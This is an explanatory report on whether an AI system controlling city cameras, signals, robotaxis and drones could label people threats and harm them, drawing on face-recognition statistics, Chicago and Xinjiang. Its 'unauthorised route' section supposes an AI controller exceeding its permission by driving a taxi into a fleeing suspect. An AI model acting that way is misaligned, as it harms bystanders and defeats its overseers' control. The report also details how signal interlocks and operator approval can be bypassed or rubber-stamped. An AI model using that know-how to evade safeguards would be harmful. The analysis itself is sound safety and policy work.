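# Could an AI system that controls many physical systems decide who is a threat and act against them?

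## The claim and the four conditions it depends on

An AI controller is an AI system that receives data from many devices and sends commands to many devices, such as street cameras and traffic signals, a fleet of driverless taxis, or armed drones. Since at least 2015, computer scientists, security specialists and urban scholars have warned, in different versions, that such systems could come to make life-and-death decisions about people. In these warnings, an AI controller judges that someone is a threat and uses a machine it controls to hurt them, without a human making the choice.

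In this argument, a system "decides" when its output determines whether something happens, much as a thermostat determines whether the boiler comes on. The system does not have to be conscious, dislike anyone or understand what a death is.

The strongest version of the argument starts from technology that already exists. Cameras can find people, software can sort them by face, number plate or how they move, and networked machines can injure them, since a car can run someone down and a drone can carry a grenade. An AI controller with access to all of these could find a person, label the person a threat and send a machine, in one unbroken sequence and faster than anyone could follow. Scale makes the prospect worse, because an army or police force that no longer needs a person to guide each weapon can use as many weapons as it can afford.

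### Where the argument comes from

The most general version of the claim comes from computer security. Bruce Schneier's *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* (2016) described the spread of networked objects as the building of a world-sized robot. Sensors collect data, computers work out what to do, and actuators (the parts that move or switch something) do it. Schneier noted that humans were still involved when drones fired at targets in war, and asked how long that would last. He also expected people to accept autonomy more readily where the results were milder than a missile strike. A year later, his *Click Here to Kill Everyone* warned that once computers act on the world physically, a fault or an attack can cause deaths as well as data loss.

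The military version of the claim is narrower and more exact. In July 2015, researchers released the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet pre-defined criteria. They excluded cruise missiles, as well as remotely piloted drones for which humans make every targeting decision. They judged that autonomous weapons were feasible within years, "practically if not legally", which separates what a machine can do from what it is allowed to do. By mid-January 2016, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 3,037 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories, and more than 17,000 other endorsers.

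In *What if*, Stuart Russell (2015), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described robotic weapons that fly around a city searching for human beings. In June 2023 he told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) why he thought small armed drones were especially dangerous. Nobody has to steer them, so one person or a small group could launch tens of thousands, conceivably millions. Russell regarded the software as the easy part. A self-driving car needs what he called eight nines of reliability, or about one failure in a hundred million, while a weapon typically needs one nine, or nine successes in ten, "if that". The obstacle for a terrorist group would be getting enough drones.

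His comparison of these drones with weapons of mass destruction has critics. In the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, the political theorist Alex Leveringhaus granted that one could make a case for banning the drones but doubted that they are weapons of mass destruction. The dispute matters more for arms control than it does here, because a single drone that picks out a single person would be enough to show that a machine can make such a decision.

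Writers on cities describe a civilian version. In *Urban Artificial Intelligence*, the geographer Federico Cugurullo (2020) called a digital platform that manages a city's services a "city brain". His main case was Alibaba's City Brain, which at that time used pictures from hundreds of cameras to control traffic lights; the company planned to extend it to safety, health, planning and governance. In a later essay for The Conversation, he discussed predictive policing, where software forecasts where crimes will happen and who will be involved, and argued that AI was gaining the power to determine who is "good" or "bad" in a city. He wrote that people were choosing to hand these decisions over, and did not think that the machines were getting out of control.

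The military and civilian versions are also converging. Human Rights Watch expects police forces to use autonomous weapons, so its report *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) assesses them under peacetime law as well as the law of war.

### An invented city

A fictional city of 10 million residents can illustrate the civilian case. One AI controller reads the city's street cameras and number-plate readers, sets the timing of its traffic signals, routes a fleet of robotaxis and dispatches police drones. Unless stated otherwise, the controller is permitted to do only these jobs, and the drones carry cameras but no weapons.

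The city is invented, but several of its parts have real counterparts. City Brain connected cameras to traffic lights, and the essay in The Conversation opens with a security drone, based on an existing product, that blocks a pedestrian's path to check his identity. The example adds a single controller over everything.

### The four conditions

For an AI controller to decide that someone is a threat and act on it, four things must hold together:

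1. The system can label a person a threat.
2. It can command a machine able to injure.
3. It has permission to use the machine in that way, or nothing blocks it.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

The harm requires all four conditions, so the failure of any one prevents it. If the controller in the invented city can read every number plate but has no category for dangerous people, taxis and drones still move around, but none of them acts against anyone. If it has that category and flags a man near the station as an armed robber, but the only machine it can send is a drone with a camera, it can do no more than film him.

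If the drone is armed but has an interlock, the controller's order to fire has no effect. An interlock is a separate device or circuit that prevents a dangerous state whatever the controlling software commands. Russell suggested to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a treaty could require something similar, a physical gap between the onboard computer of a human-piloted weapon and its firing circuit, so that nobody could make the weapon autonomous just by changing the software. Without an interlock, the man's safety depends on someone seeing, understanding and cancelling the order before the drone fires.

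The labelling condition is easier to meet than it may appear, because the label does not have to be correct. Critics of autonomous weapons have often stressed how poorly machines judge people. In Nautilus' *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* (2018), the physicist Sidney Perkowitz imagined an AI that aims and fires better than any soldier but lacks the wider intelligence to tell whether the target is appropriate. At about the same time, editors at Scientific American objected in *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* that the AI of the day could not work out people's intentions. AI has changed a great deal since then, but poor judgment is still a reason to keep such a system away from weapons. How often a system mislabels people is a question of evidence, but poor judgment does not make it harmless, because it can still act on a wrong label.

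The labelling condition also distinguishes a decision about a person from an accident. Cugurullo described the driverless pods of Masdar City, a planned settlement in Abu Dhabi, which ran underground along a line of sensors in the road and could detect nothing else. When he asked a manager what would happen if he walked in front of one, the manager said it would run him over. The designers had walled off the tunnels to keep people out. Such a pod could kill a pedestrian without having labelled him. Networked machines can therefore cause deaths even when the labelling condition isn't met, but those deaths are a matter for ordinary safety engineering.

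The chance that all four conditions hold can be no greater than the chance of the least likely one, so one dependable barrier is enough to keep it low. But multiplying the four separate chances would be a mistake, because the conditions aren't independent. For example, a city that arms its drones because officers react too slowly also has a motive to stop requiring an officer's approval. If it made both changes in one decision, that decision would satisfy three of the conditions.

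### Ability, authority and the loop

Much confusion on this subject comes from treating a system's technical ability as if it were decision authority. Technical ability is everything a system could do with the machines it can reach. Decision authority is permission, given by rules or by design, to decide whether to use force without needing further approval from anyone else.

A system can have the physical power to harm people without the authority to penalise them, and vice versa. A robotaxi has the mass and speed to kill a pedestrian, but nobody has authorised it to. Speed cameras have the authority to penalise people but no power to injure them. As Schneier and Jon Penney point out in *AI and Microdirectives* (2023), these systems issue a citation to a car's owner based on the number plate, and the owner counts as guilty unless he names another driver.

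Authority "in design" means that engineers can grant it without a written rule. If they deliberately build a drone to fire as soon as the software finds a match, they have given it decision authority, even if no regulation mentions the drone. If they only forget to add a barrier, they have not given the system authority, but nothing blocks it from acting. The condition on permission has two halves to cover both cases.

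The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines the usual terms for weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, such as a homing missile that chases the aircraft a pilot chose. An operator-supervised weapon still counts as autonomous, even though its operator can watch and halt its engagements.

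Public debate more often refers to a loop, the cycle from sensing to action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, as when a remotely piloted drone fires only on its pilot's command. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when an air-defence gun fires at incoming missiles unless its operator stops it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) drew these distinctions and cautioned that where supervision is very limited, the human is in effect out of the loop.

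Major Jason DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, thinks that the image of a loop is no longer useful. His civilian example is adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when there is an obstacle ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop includes steering and the choice to switch the system on, but on the loop if it includes only the control of speed and distance, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. Similarly, an official in the invented city who approves the controller's patrol plan every morning is "in the loop" of police dispatch if the loop is drawn broadly, but has no part in what one drone does to one person that afternoon. The phrases are still useful shorthand as long as they come with a statement of exactly which act the person approves or can stop.

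### Three routes to the same result

All four conditions could be met in three ways, which differ in where the permission comes from and what the people nearby are doing.

On the delegated route, someone gives the system authority on purpose. Suppose the city council passes an ordinance that lets police drones fire an electric-shock dart at anyone the controller identifies as aiming a gun at a crowd. A drone then fires at a woman without an officer approving the shot. The council approved such shots in advance, and the controller decided that she met the ordinance's condition.

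Under nominal approval, the rules require an officer to confirm every use of force. The controller is officially only a decision-support system, which is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. But suppose the officer receives hundreds of alerts in a shift, each with a photograph, a threat score and a few seconds to respond, and she confirms them all. The software's output then determines who gets hurt, even though she holds the authority. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough "automation bias".

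On the unauthorised route, the system acts outside its permission. For example, a controller might be allowed to direct robotaxis but not to use them against people. If it is told to stop a fleeing suspect from leaving the district, it might steer an empty taxi into his path at speed. It might do this because of a software fault, or because hitting him was a way to carry out the instruction and nothing in the design ruled it out. A hacker who took over the fleet to kill someone would be a different case, because a person would have chosen the victim.

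The routes need different remedies. A council can repeal an ordinance, but that would not stop a taxi that was never supposed to hit anyone. An interlock might stop the taxi, but it would not help the woman in the square, because a city that wants its drones to fire will not install one.

### The sceptical reply

In the main reply to the argument, sceptics accept most of its premises. Cameras find people, software classifies them, and some machines can kill. But sceptics doubt that ability, connection and permission often occur together in the same system. City Brain, as Cugurullo described it, was connected to cameras and traffic lights, but its job was to manage traffic. The pods in Masdar City could kill someone but could not detect whether a person was in the tunnel. Speed cameras have authority but no means of force. An armed quadcopter may be able to find and attack a person by itself,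 but that does not mean it is connected to a city's cameras or taxis.

Some of the best support for this reply comes from people who make the argument it answers. The world-size robot in Schneier's 2017 essay has no central brain and no single goal, and different people control different parts of it. Cugurullo offers Neom, a Saudi development, as a sign of the AI-run city to come, but even Neom is supposed to have many AI systems rather than one. Russell told the Lords in 2023 that most people in his field were surprised by how slowly autonomous weapons had arrived, and he attributed part of the delay to officials' worry about breaking the laws of war. The invented city leaves out much of this division and caution. Its one controller operates across a police force, a traffic department and a taxi fleet, and a sceptic would ask who agreed to that and why.

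Defenders of the argument can answer that these separations depend on ownership, law and caution, all of which can change without any new invention. People built Schneier's robot inadvertently, out of everyday objects, and it grows more capable as they connect more of them. Cugurullo describes the handover of decisions as deliberate and already under way. The disagreement is therefore mostly about institutions and engineering, and about whether the barriers between sensing, acting and being allowed to act will survive once somebody has a reason to remove them.

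## How a system labels a person a threat, and how often it is wrong

An AI controller would label someone a threat through a series of steps, each of which can go wrong. Most of these steps are routine data processing that police forces already do.

### From a camera image to a label

Suppose a man walks out of the main station in the invented city. The controller first has to detect him, which means finding a person or a face in the camera's picture. This depends heavily on the camera. The London police's fixed cameras in Croydon need 80 pixels between a person's eyes for an accurate match, according to their supplier's case study (reported in the trade publication Biometric Update, *Bedroq wins £263K contract for Met Police fixed facial recognition cameras*). A city that put up its cameras to watch traffic may get few usable faces from them.

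Next, the controller identifies him. Face-recognition software turns his face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for stored photographs. The controller can also identify him by his number plate or phone, but someone else may be driving the car or carrying the phone.

Once the controller has a person's name, it can join the records that different agencies hold on that person, such as arrests, addresses, journeys and contacts. If the name is wrong, it attaches someone else's history to the person. The controller then computes a score from the joined records. The score may be a count of suspicious facts, a weighted sum or the output of a trained model such as the Israeli army's Lavender, which rated people in Gaza.

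Finally, the controller applies a threshold, the score above which it flags a person. UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* describes a Metropolitan Police trial in which the software returns a possible match only above a threshold informed by independent testing. A trained officer then reviews the match alongside other information. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more harmless ones. Unless the scores separate the two groups completely, any threshold will miss some wanted people or flag some harmless ones.

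### Recognising a known person and predicting a dangerous one

The controller could label the man at the station a threat for two reasons. It might recognise him as someone the police already want, or it might predict that he is about to hurt someone, even though the police have never heard of him. In the first case, someone else has already decided that he is dangerous, or at least wanted, and put his photograph on a watchlist, so the software only has to check whether his face matches it.

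Face recognition is fairly easy to test. An officer can often check a match within minutes by asking the person who they are. Testers can also put volunteers' photographs on a watchlist, send the volunteers past the cameras and count how many the software recognizes.

Prediction is much harder to test, partly because attackers are rare. If a tester runs n known attackers through a system and it misses none, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a 99% detection rate would therefore take about 300 attackers, even if the system caught them all. Few cities have that many to test on, and the ones they have were all caught, so they may differ from attackers who were not.

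Acting on a prediction also makes it harder to tell whether the prediction was right. If the police detain a man the system has flagged as a likely attacker and no attack follows, nobody learns whether he would have attacked. If they watch him more closely, they are more likely to find a reason to arrest him, and the arrest then looks like proof that the prediction was right.

### What rarity does to the flags

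Even a system with very low error rates can produce mostly wrong flags if it is looking for something rare. The calculation needs three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of the people examined who really are threats. The detection rate, d, is the share of real threats that the system flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags. The share of flagged people who are real threats is then:

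(d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The numerator is the real threats that the system flags, and the denominator is everyone it flags, both as shares of the people examined.

Suppose that 100 of the invented city's 10 million residents are planning attacks, so the base rate is one in 100,000. The controller scans every resident once and flags 99% of the attackers and 0.1% of the harmless people. It therefore flags 99 attackers and about 10,000 harmless people. Although it classifies more than 99% of residents correctly, only about 1% of the people it flags are planning attacks.

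Cutting the false-positive rate helps far more than catching more attackers. At a rate of 0.001%, the controller flags about 100 harmless people along with the 99 attackers, so about half of the people it flags are attackers. Catching all 100 attackers at the original false-positive rate would barely help, because the system would still flag the same 10,000 harmless people.

But a city with cameras on every street scans each resident repeatedly. If each scan of a harmless person has the same chance f of a false flag, independent of the other scans, the chance of at least one false flag in k scans is 1 − (1 − f)^k. The table shows the results for a single scan and for one scan a day for 30 days.

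| False-positive rate per scan | Scans per resident | Harmless people flagged at least once | Share of flagged people who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| 0.1% | 30 | about 296,000 | about 0.03% |
| 0.001% | 1 | about 100 | about 50% |
| 0.001% | 30 | about 3,000 | about 3% |

Repeated scans can also reduce false flags if the controller flags only people who exceed the threshold on two separate scans. If errors on the two scans are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per scan means that one in a million harmless people would be flagged. The controller would then flag about 98 attackers and 10 harmless people, so about nine in ten flags would be correct.

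However, face recognition errors are unlikely to be independent. A man who looks like a wanted robber at one camera still looks like him at the next. If the errors repeat perfectly, the second scan rules out none of the 10,000 harmless people, and an operator who sees two matches may wrongly take the second as confirmation. A supplier who says that repeated sightings make a system reliable therefore needs to show that errors on one scan do not predict errors on the next.

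### Live face recognition in London

Police face recognition now has lower error rates than any in the table. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) scanned more than three million faces and got 10 false alerts, the force announced in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). That is a rate of 0.0003%, or about three per million. Officers did not stop four of the 10 people, and they spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. The deployments led to 962 arrests, none of them because of a false alert.

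The annual report behind these figures was still the latest when Biometric Update published *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. A later statement from the force, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gave 12 false alerts from more than three million faces "last year", about the same rate.

If each of the 962 arrests began with a correct alert, about 99% of the Met's alerts were right. This is partly because the false-positive rate was low and partly because the base rate was much higher than in the invented city. The Met made one arrest for about every 3,100 faces, while the city has one attacker for every 100,000 residents. The Met concentrates its cameras in areas with more crime, and its watchlists include people wanted by the courts and offenders under court-imposed conditions as well as suspects in violent crimes.

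A trial at London's railway stations shows how much the base rate matters. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces between February and July and got one alert, which was false. The trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time, according to figures that Liberty Investigates obtained and Biometric Update reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The rate of false alerts per face was, if anything, slightly lower than the Met's, yet all of the trial's alerts were wrong because there was only one. At the Met's arrest rate, scanning that many faces would have led to about 160 arrests. Perhaps few wanted people passed through those stations, or perhaps the system missed them; we can't tell which from the number of alerts.

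Small trials can also make a system look more accurate than the evidence shows. Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after it scanned 180,000 faces and produced 61 alerts, all correct, as Biometric Update reported in *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. But even at the Met's error rate, a force would expect fewer than one false alert from 180,000 faces. By the earlier 3/n rule, the Sussex system's false-positive rate could still be about five times the Met's.

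Averages can hide differences between groups, too. Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force told the public that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Ten alerts are too few for a precise estimate, but to judge whether eight out of 10 is surprising, an assessor also needs to know the ethnic make-up of the crowd that passed the cameras. If half of the passers-by were black and the system treated everyone alike, eight or more of the 10 false alerts would involve black people about one time in 18 by chance. If a fifth were black, that would happen less than one time in 10,000.

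Campaigners raise a more serious kind of error, wrongful arrest. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), Big Brother Watch points to a man whom police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match, and wants the Met to stop using the technology until Parliament has legislated. The Met's claim of no wrongful arrests covers only live alerts in one reporting year, so both statements could be true.

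Even a correct match does not establish that the person is dangerous. In one case the Met presents as a success, cameras in Lewisham identified a registered sex offender who was barred by court order from using software that hid his browsing history. Officers found a private browser in use, and he went to prison. The alert correctly identified him as a man on the list, but it did not measure whether he was a danger to the people around him at the time. A controller that treated every match as a threat would be assuming a danger that the software had not measured.

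At the Met's error rate, a single scan of everyone in the invented city would flag about 30 harmless people. If the system also caught 99 of the 100 attackers, about three quarters of its flags would be right. But this assumes the police already have the attackers' photographs on a watchlist. If nobody has identified an attacker, face recognition has no photograph to match, and the controller must rely on prediction instead.

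### Chicago's list

In 2013, the Chicago Police Department piloted the Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people estimated to be at the highest risk of gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), the RAND Corporation's evaluation of the pilot, explains that the first version of the model predicted who would be killed. The public, however, knew the list as one of likely shooters.

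The model used only two inputs. The first was the number of people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims. The second was the number of later victims who had been arrested with someone who had been arrested with the subject. The model added up these links over five years and gave recent ones more weight. For some people with many links, it estimated risks thousands of times higher than the general public's. The developers suspected that this was an artefact of the fitted curve and capped the multiplier at "500+". Police staff then adjusted the list using their own intelligence data, so the final 426 people were not simply the highest scorers.

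Over the following year, Chicago had 405 homicides, and three of the victims were on the list. That was 0.7% of the people on the list, compared with 0.003% of residents with no criminal record. People on the list were more than 200 times as likely to be killed as those residents, but more than 99% of them were not killed that year. Saunders and colleagues warn that relative improvements can mislead. If a method goes from finding one future killer per 100,000 people to finding six, its makers can claim a 500% improvement even though it still misses nearly all future killers.

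The evaluation also examined how being on the list affected people. The researchers compared listed people with other arrestees, weighted statistically to closely resemble them. Listed people were no more or less likely to be shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but only nine listed people and five in the matched group were arrested for one.

One explanation, according to the police, was that they looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting, even though its scores estimated who might be a victim. The software did not distinguish people who threatened others from people who were in danger, and district commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. In more than two thirds of the presentations the researchers observed at police management meetings, nobody mentioned the list.

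The Chicago police replied that RAND had tested an early version that had since "evolved greatly", Fortune (2016) reported. The reply has some merit, since the evaluation measured the effects of using the list and did not test the model's validity. According to the developers, 29% of the top 400 people identified by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a large improvement, but the figure counts victims as well as shooters, and the other 71% were not involved. The list also grew, and by 2016 more than 280,000 Chicagoans, about one resident in ten, had a score high enough to draw the department's attention, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*.

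### The Xinjiang platform

The Chicago police often ignored their list, but the authorities in Xinjiang, in north-west China, acted on their system's flags on an enormous scale. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects data on the region's residents and sends officers to investigate people it flags. *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes how Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the police app that connects to the platform and hired a security company to reverse-engineer it.

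The platform receives data from street cameras, checkpoints, devices that log nearby phones and computers, and officials' visits to homes, and links it to each person's national identity number. Much of the flagging appeared to follow simple rules. For example, officers were supposed to investigate if the person driving a car was not its registered owner. Other triggers included using too much electricity, leaving one's registered area without permission and staying abroad "for too long". The app listed 36 types of person for special attention and 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. Human Rights Watch never had access to the central system, so it could not establish how much statistical prediction the system did. But the app's rules were crude, and many of the behaviours they flagged were legal and had no clear connection with violence.

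The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) states that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the detention camps, and criminally detained another 706. They put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and recorded 5,508 as impossible to detain for the time being. About two thirds of the flagged people had therefore been detained by the time officials wrote the bulletin.

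These figures show much of what a flag could lead to, but almost nothing about how accurate the flags were. The four categories cover all but 419 of the people, and none is for people whom officers checked and found harmless. A high detention rate could mean that the flags were accurate, or that officers detained whomever the platform named, which Human Rights Watch found they were under strong pressure to do. Supervisors used the app to score officials on how well they completed their tasks, and the same campaign detained officials it considered disloyal.

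The officers who checked the flags found errors. Some of the flagged people had moved away, some phones were not registered in their users' real names, and some identity documents belonged to dead people and were still in use by others. The officials who wrote the bulletin called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and told local authorities to pursue them, so mistakes in the records could make a person seem more suspicious instead of casting doubt on the flag.

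The platform also shows that a system needs little intelligence to label people as threats. Another leaked document, the Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), reported 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account at least three times. A database query could produce that list. The people on it became leads for the police because officials had decided the pattern was suspicious and the rest of the apparatus was ready to act on it.

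### How often people get it wrong

Defenders of automated labelling can reasonably reply that people also misidentify threats. Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, describes an example from August 2009 in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded.

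Ramos concludes that humans must still make the decision to kill, because they can judge context and intent in ways he thinks machines cannot. He also accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. His case supports the reply better than it supports his conclusion, since an experienced man with good information still made the wrong decision. But it is only one case and gives no error rate. It also shows that human sources can all be wrong together, as repeated camera scans can.

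Formulas often do better than people in studies that compare the two. Reviewing earlier research, Saunders and colleagues describe statistical risk assessments as more reliable and valid than the expert opinions they replaced, though only moderately accurate. Findings like these were the basis for hopes about prediction tools in policing. In 2016, a Stanford-based study panel argued in AI100's *Public Safety and Security (Annotated)* that such tools, if deployed well, could reduce human bias.

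*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* compared software with a dedicated crime analyst in predicting where crimes would occur. The software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analyst. Patrols that followed its forecasts were associated with an average 7.4% reduction in crime volume, while patrols that followed the analyst's had no significant effect. Saunders and colleagues point out that some of the study's authors had developed the software. More importantly for threat labels, the experiment tested predictions about places rather than people, and a wrong prediction about a person can do far more harm than an unnecessary patrol on a quiet street.

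A fair comparison would give people and software the same faces or records, ask them the same question and check their answers against independently established facts. It would count missed threats as well as false flags, and it would account for scale. Suppose a police officer wrongly suspects 1% of harmless people, ten times the controller's rate of 0.1%. If she looks closely at 200 harmless people in a shift, she makes about two mistakes. If the controller examines 10 million, it makes about 10,000. The controller is less likely to misjudge any one harmless person, but it does far more damage because it can examine everyone, and nobody could afford enough officers to do that.

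An automated system can also repeat one error across a whole city. If every camera uses the same software and the same photograph of a robber, they may all mistake the same man for him, whereas if one police officer made that mistake, her colleague might not.

### What an assessor should ask for

A single accuracy figure is close to useless for judging a particular system. The assessor needs the threshold and the detection and false-positive rates at that threshold. The choice of threshold also implies a judgment about how harmful each kind of error is. If a wrong flag does harm F and a missed threat does harm M, flagging a person makes sense only when the probability that he is a threat exceeds F / (F + M). Saunders and colleagues cite a study that used a threshold of 0.50 to identify problem police officers, which treats missing a bad officer as exactly as harmful as flagging a good one.

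Some criminologists argue that missing a future offender usually does more harm than flagging a harmless person, which would justify a low threshold for flagging people. That may be right when the flag leads to an offer of help, but it is much harder to defend when the response is invasive, and hardest when it is force. If the invented city's controller attacked everyone it flagged at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the policy would prevent as much harm as it caused only if missing one attacker did as much harm as attacking about 100 innocent residents.

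The assessor should then ask who took part in the tests and which version of the software was tested. Britain's National Physical Laboratory found strong results for algorithms from NEC and Idemia, but an older algorithm from Cognitec showed disproportionate differences between demographic groups, according to Biometric Update. Test results apply only to the product and conditions tested, so software that does well with volunteers facing a camera in bright light may do worse with a crowd on a wet evening.

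The base rate depends on where the system operates and whom it is looking for. LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital* reports that the British government plans a law under which police could use face recognition only where officers believe wanted people could be present. Such a rule would protect privacy and raise the share of alerts that are correct. In the same article, a senior Met officer supports a national watchlist. This would help police find offenders who travel, but each extra photograph would give every passer-by another chance of a false match.

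The assessor also needs to know what happens to flagged people, with counts for every outcome, including people whom officers checked and cleared. Police do not always keep such records. Britain's police inspectorate has suggested that forces lack the data to judge how well face recognition works as an investigative tool, and the data-protection regulator found that the Met did not officially record how many staff had completed its live face-recognition training, as Biometric Update reported in *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The harm done by a given error rate can also vary greatly, depending on what the system can do to the people it flags. In the invented city, 10,000 false flags would mean 10,000 people followed by a camera drone, but those people could be injured if the controller could also send something able to hurt them.

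## What an AI could do with traffic signals, cars and other civilian machines

A mistaken threat flag in the invented city becomes dangerous once the controller can command a machine that can injure people. The camera drones can't injure anyone, and the traffic signals can do so only indirectly, by letting crossing streams of traffic go at the same time. The robotaxis can kill, but a controller that can send a taxi down a street can't necessarily make it hit someone there, because the taxi's own computer does the driving. For each kind of machine, an assessor has to find out what a remote command can change and what stops a dangerous command.

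### Traffic signals

A cabinet beside each junction holds a small computer that reads the road sensors and switches the lights. Engineers call it a traffic controller, but this report calls it a junction controller to distinguish it from the city's AI controller. Some junction controllers follow a fixed timetable, and others lengthen or shorten green lights according to the traffic. The road agency runs central management software that collects reports from the junctions and can send them new timings. An AI that manages a city's traffic would probably work through this software.

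A conflict monitor, also called a malfunction management unit, sits between the junction controller and the lamps. It is an interlock in the strict sense (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, *Green Lights Forever*, 2014). Engineers set the permitted combinations on a circuit board by wiring together the movements that may have green at the same time. A junction with eight movements has only 28 pairs, so a technician can check every one. If the controller tries to switch on two greens that the board doesn't connect, the monitor overrides it and forces the lights into a safe state, such as flashing red. It does the same if a yellow or red light is too short. The junction stays in that state until someone resets it by hand.

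The University of Michigan researchers tested a working network of just under 100 signals with the road agency's cooperation. Its wireless links had no encryption, and its devices still had their factory passwords. The team could change the lights at a real junction on command, and an intruder at any point on the network could have sent commands to every junction. But no command sent over the network could keep conflicting green lights on, because the monitor would have overridden it.

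The monitor did not stop commands that used only permitted states. An intruder could turn every light red, cut greens short, disrupt the timing between neighbouring junctions or slow down an emergency vehicle. An intruder could also trigger the monitor to take over, which only a technician at the cabinet can undo, so signals could be disabled faster than crews could restore them. The monitor prevents crashes by causing delay, so it offers no protection when delay itself is harmful.

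The details about passwords and radios describe one American agency as it was in 2014. The interlock is still standard equipment. Slides for *Understanding the Security of Traffic Signal Infrastructure* (2019) describe such units in two cabinet standards, both meant to keep signals out of dangerous states even when the junction controller malfunctions. But Ghena and colleagues point out that someone who opens the cabinet can remove the interlock and then show green in all four directions. An AI controller that only sends commands would need a person to do that.

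An assessor should also check that no software can access the monitor's settings. In one full-body scanner that researchers studied, the controlling software could override the electronic safety controls.

### What a city lets its traffic AI change

Hangzhou's City Brain can change traffic signals without human approval. In an early trial, engineers connected 128 signals to the system, and it could alter the lights automatically for ambulances, according to CGTN's *Hangzhou*. A local public-security official said that this happened in real time, whereas officers previously had to monitor the traffic by hand. The system later coordinated more than 1,000 signals, according to a CNN report relayed in Gardner Business Media's *Chinese City Uses Alibaba AI System to Curb Congestion*. Beijing Review's *Free Flowing* reports that the system reassesses and adjusts its control of the lights at expressway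 entrances every two minutes.

In a field test of the system in October 2018, an ambulance drove seven kilometres through 21 sets of lights in about 14 minutes, on a route that normally took nearly half an hour, as Li reported in *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (2018). The test shows that the system can clear a path for one chosen vehicle, though a single staged drive can't show how much time it usually saves.

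Newer systems have similar powers. The Shanghai government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025) reports that in one scheme, the AI lengthened the east–west phase and shortened the north–south one, and average speeds rose by 14.4%. The system also sends out more than 50 alerts a day about traffic anomalies, which police officers handle. In Beijing's Tongzhou district, a system switches between signal control methods as traffic rises and falls. *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, lists the system's response to exceptional conditions among its remaining weaknesses.

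Officials in these cities let software control how long people wait at traffic signals. Their stated purpose is smoother traffic, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the software judges anyone. But it has to single out an ambulance to clear a route for it, and a city could use the same function to delay a particular vehicle.

### Who drives a driverless car

A robotaxi's on-board computer steers, brakes and accelerates. When it meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can request help from a remote worker. In early 2026, Aurora and other American companies described this work in letters to Senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, wrote that its staff can only advise, and that neither they nor an intruder can remotely operate the steering, brakes or accelerator. At May Mobility, remote staff can approve a manoeuvre outside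 the car's pre-approved behaviour, but the on-board system can still reject, adjust or delay it.

Delay is one reason to have a car's own computer drive it rather than a remote worker. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels more than three metres in 250 milliseconds, and as far again before a reply arrives, even if the remote worker reacts instantly.

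Some companies do let remote operators move their cars. Tesla's letter lists commands to change the destination, lock or unlock the doors, reboot systems and nudge the car a short distance. As a last resort, an operator may drive the car directly at up to 10 miles per hour, but only from a standstill and only if the on-board system grants access. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training. A car moving at 10 miles per hour could still crush someone against a wall, although it has only a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30.

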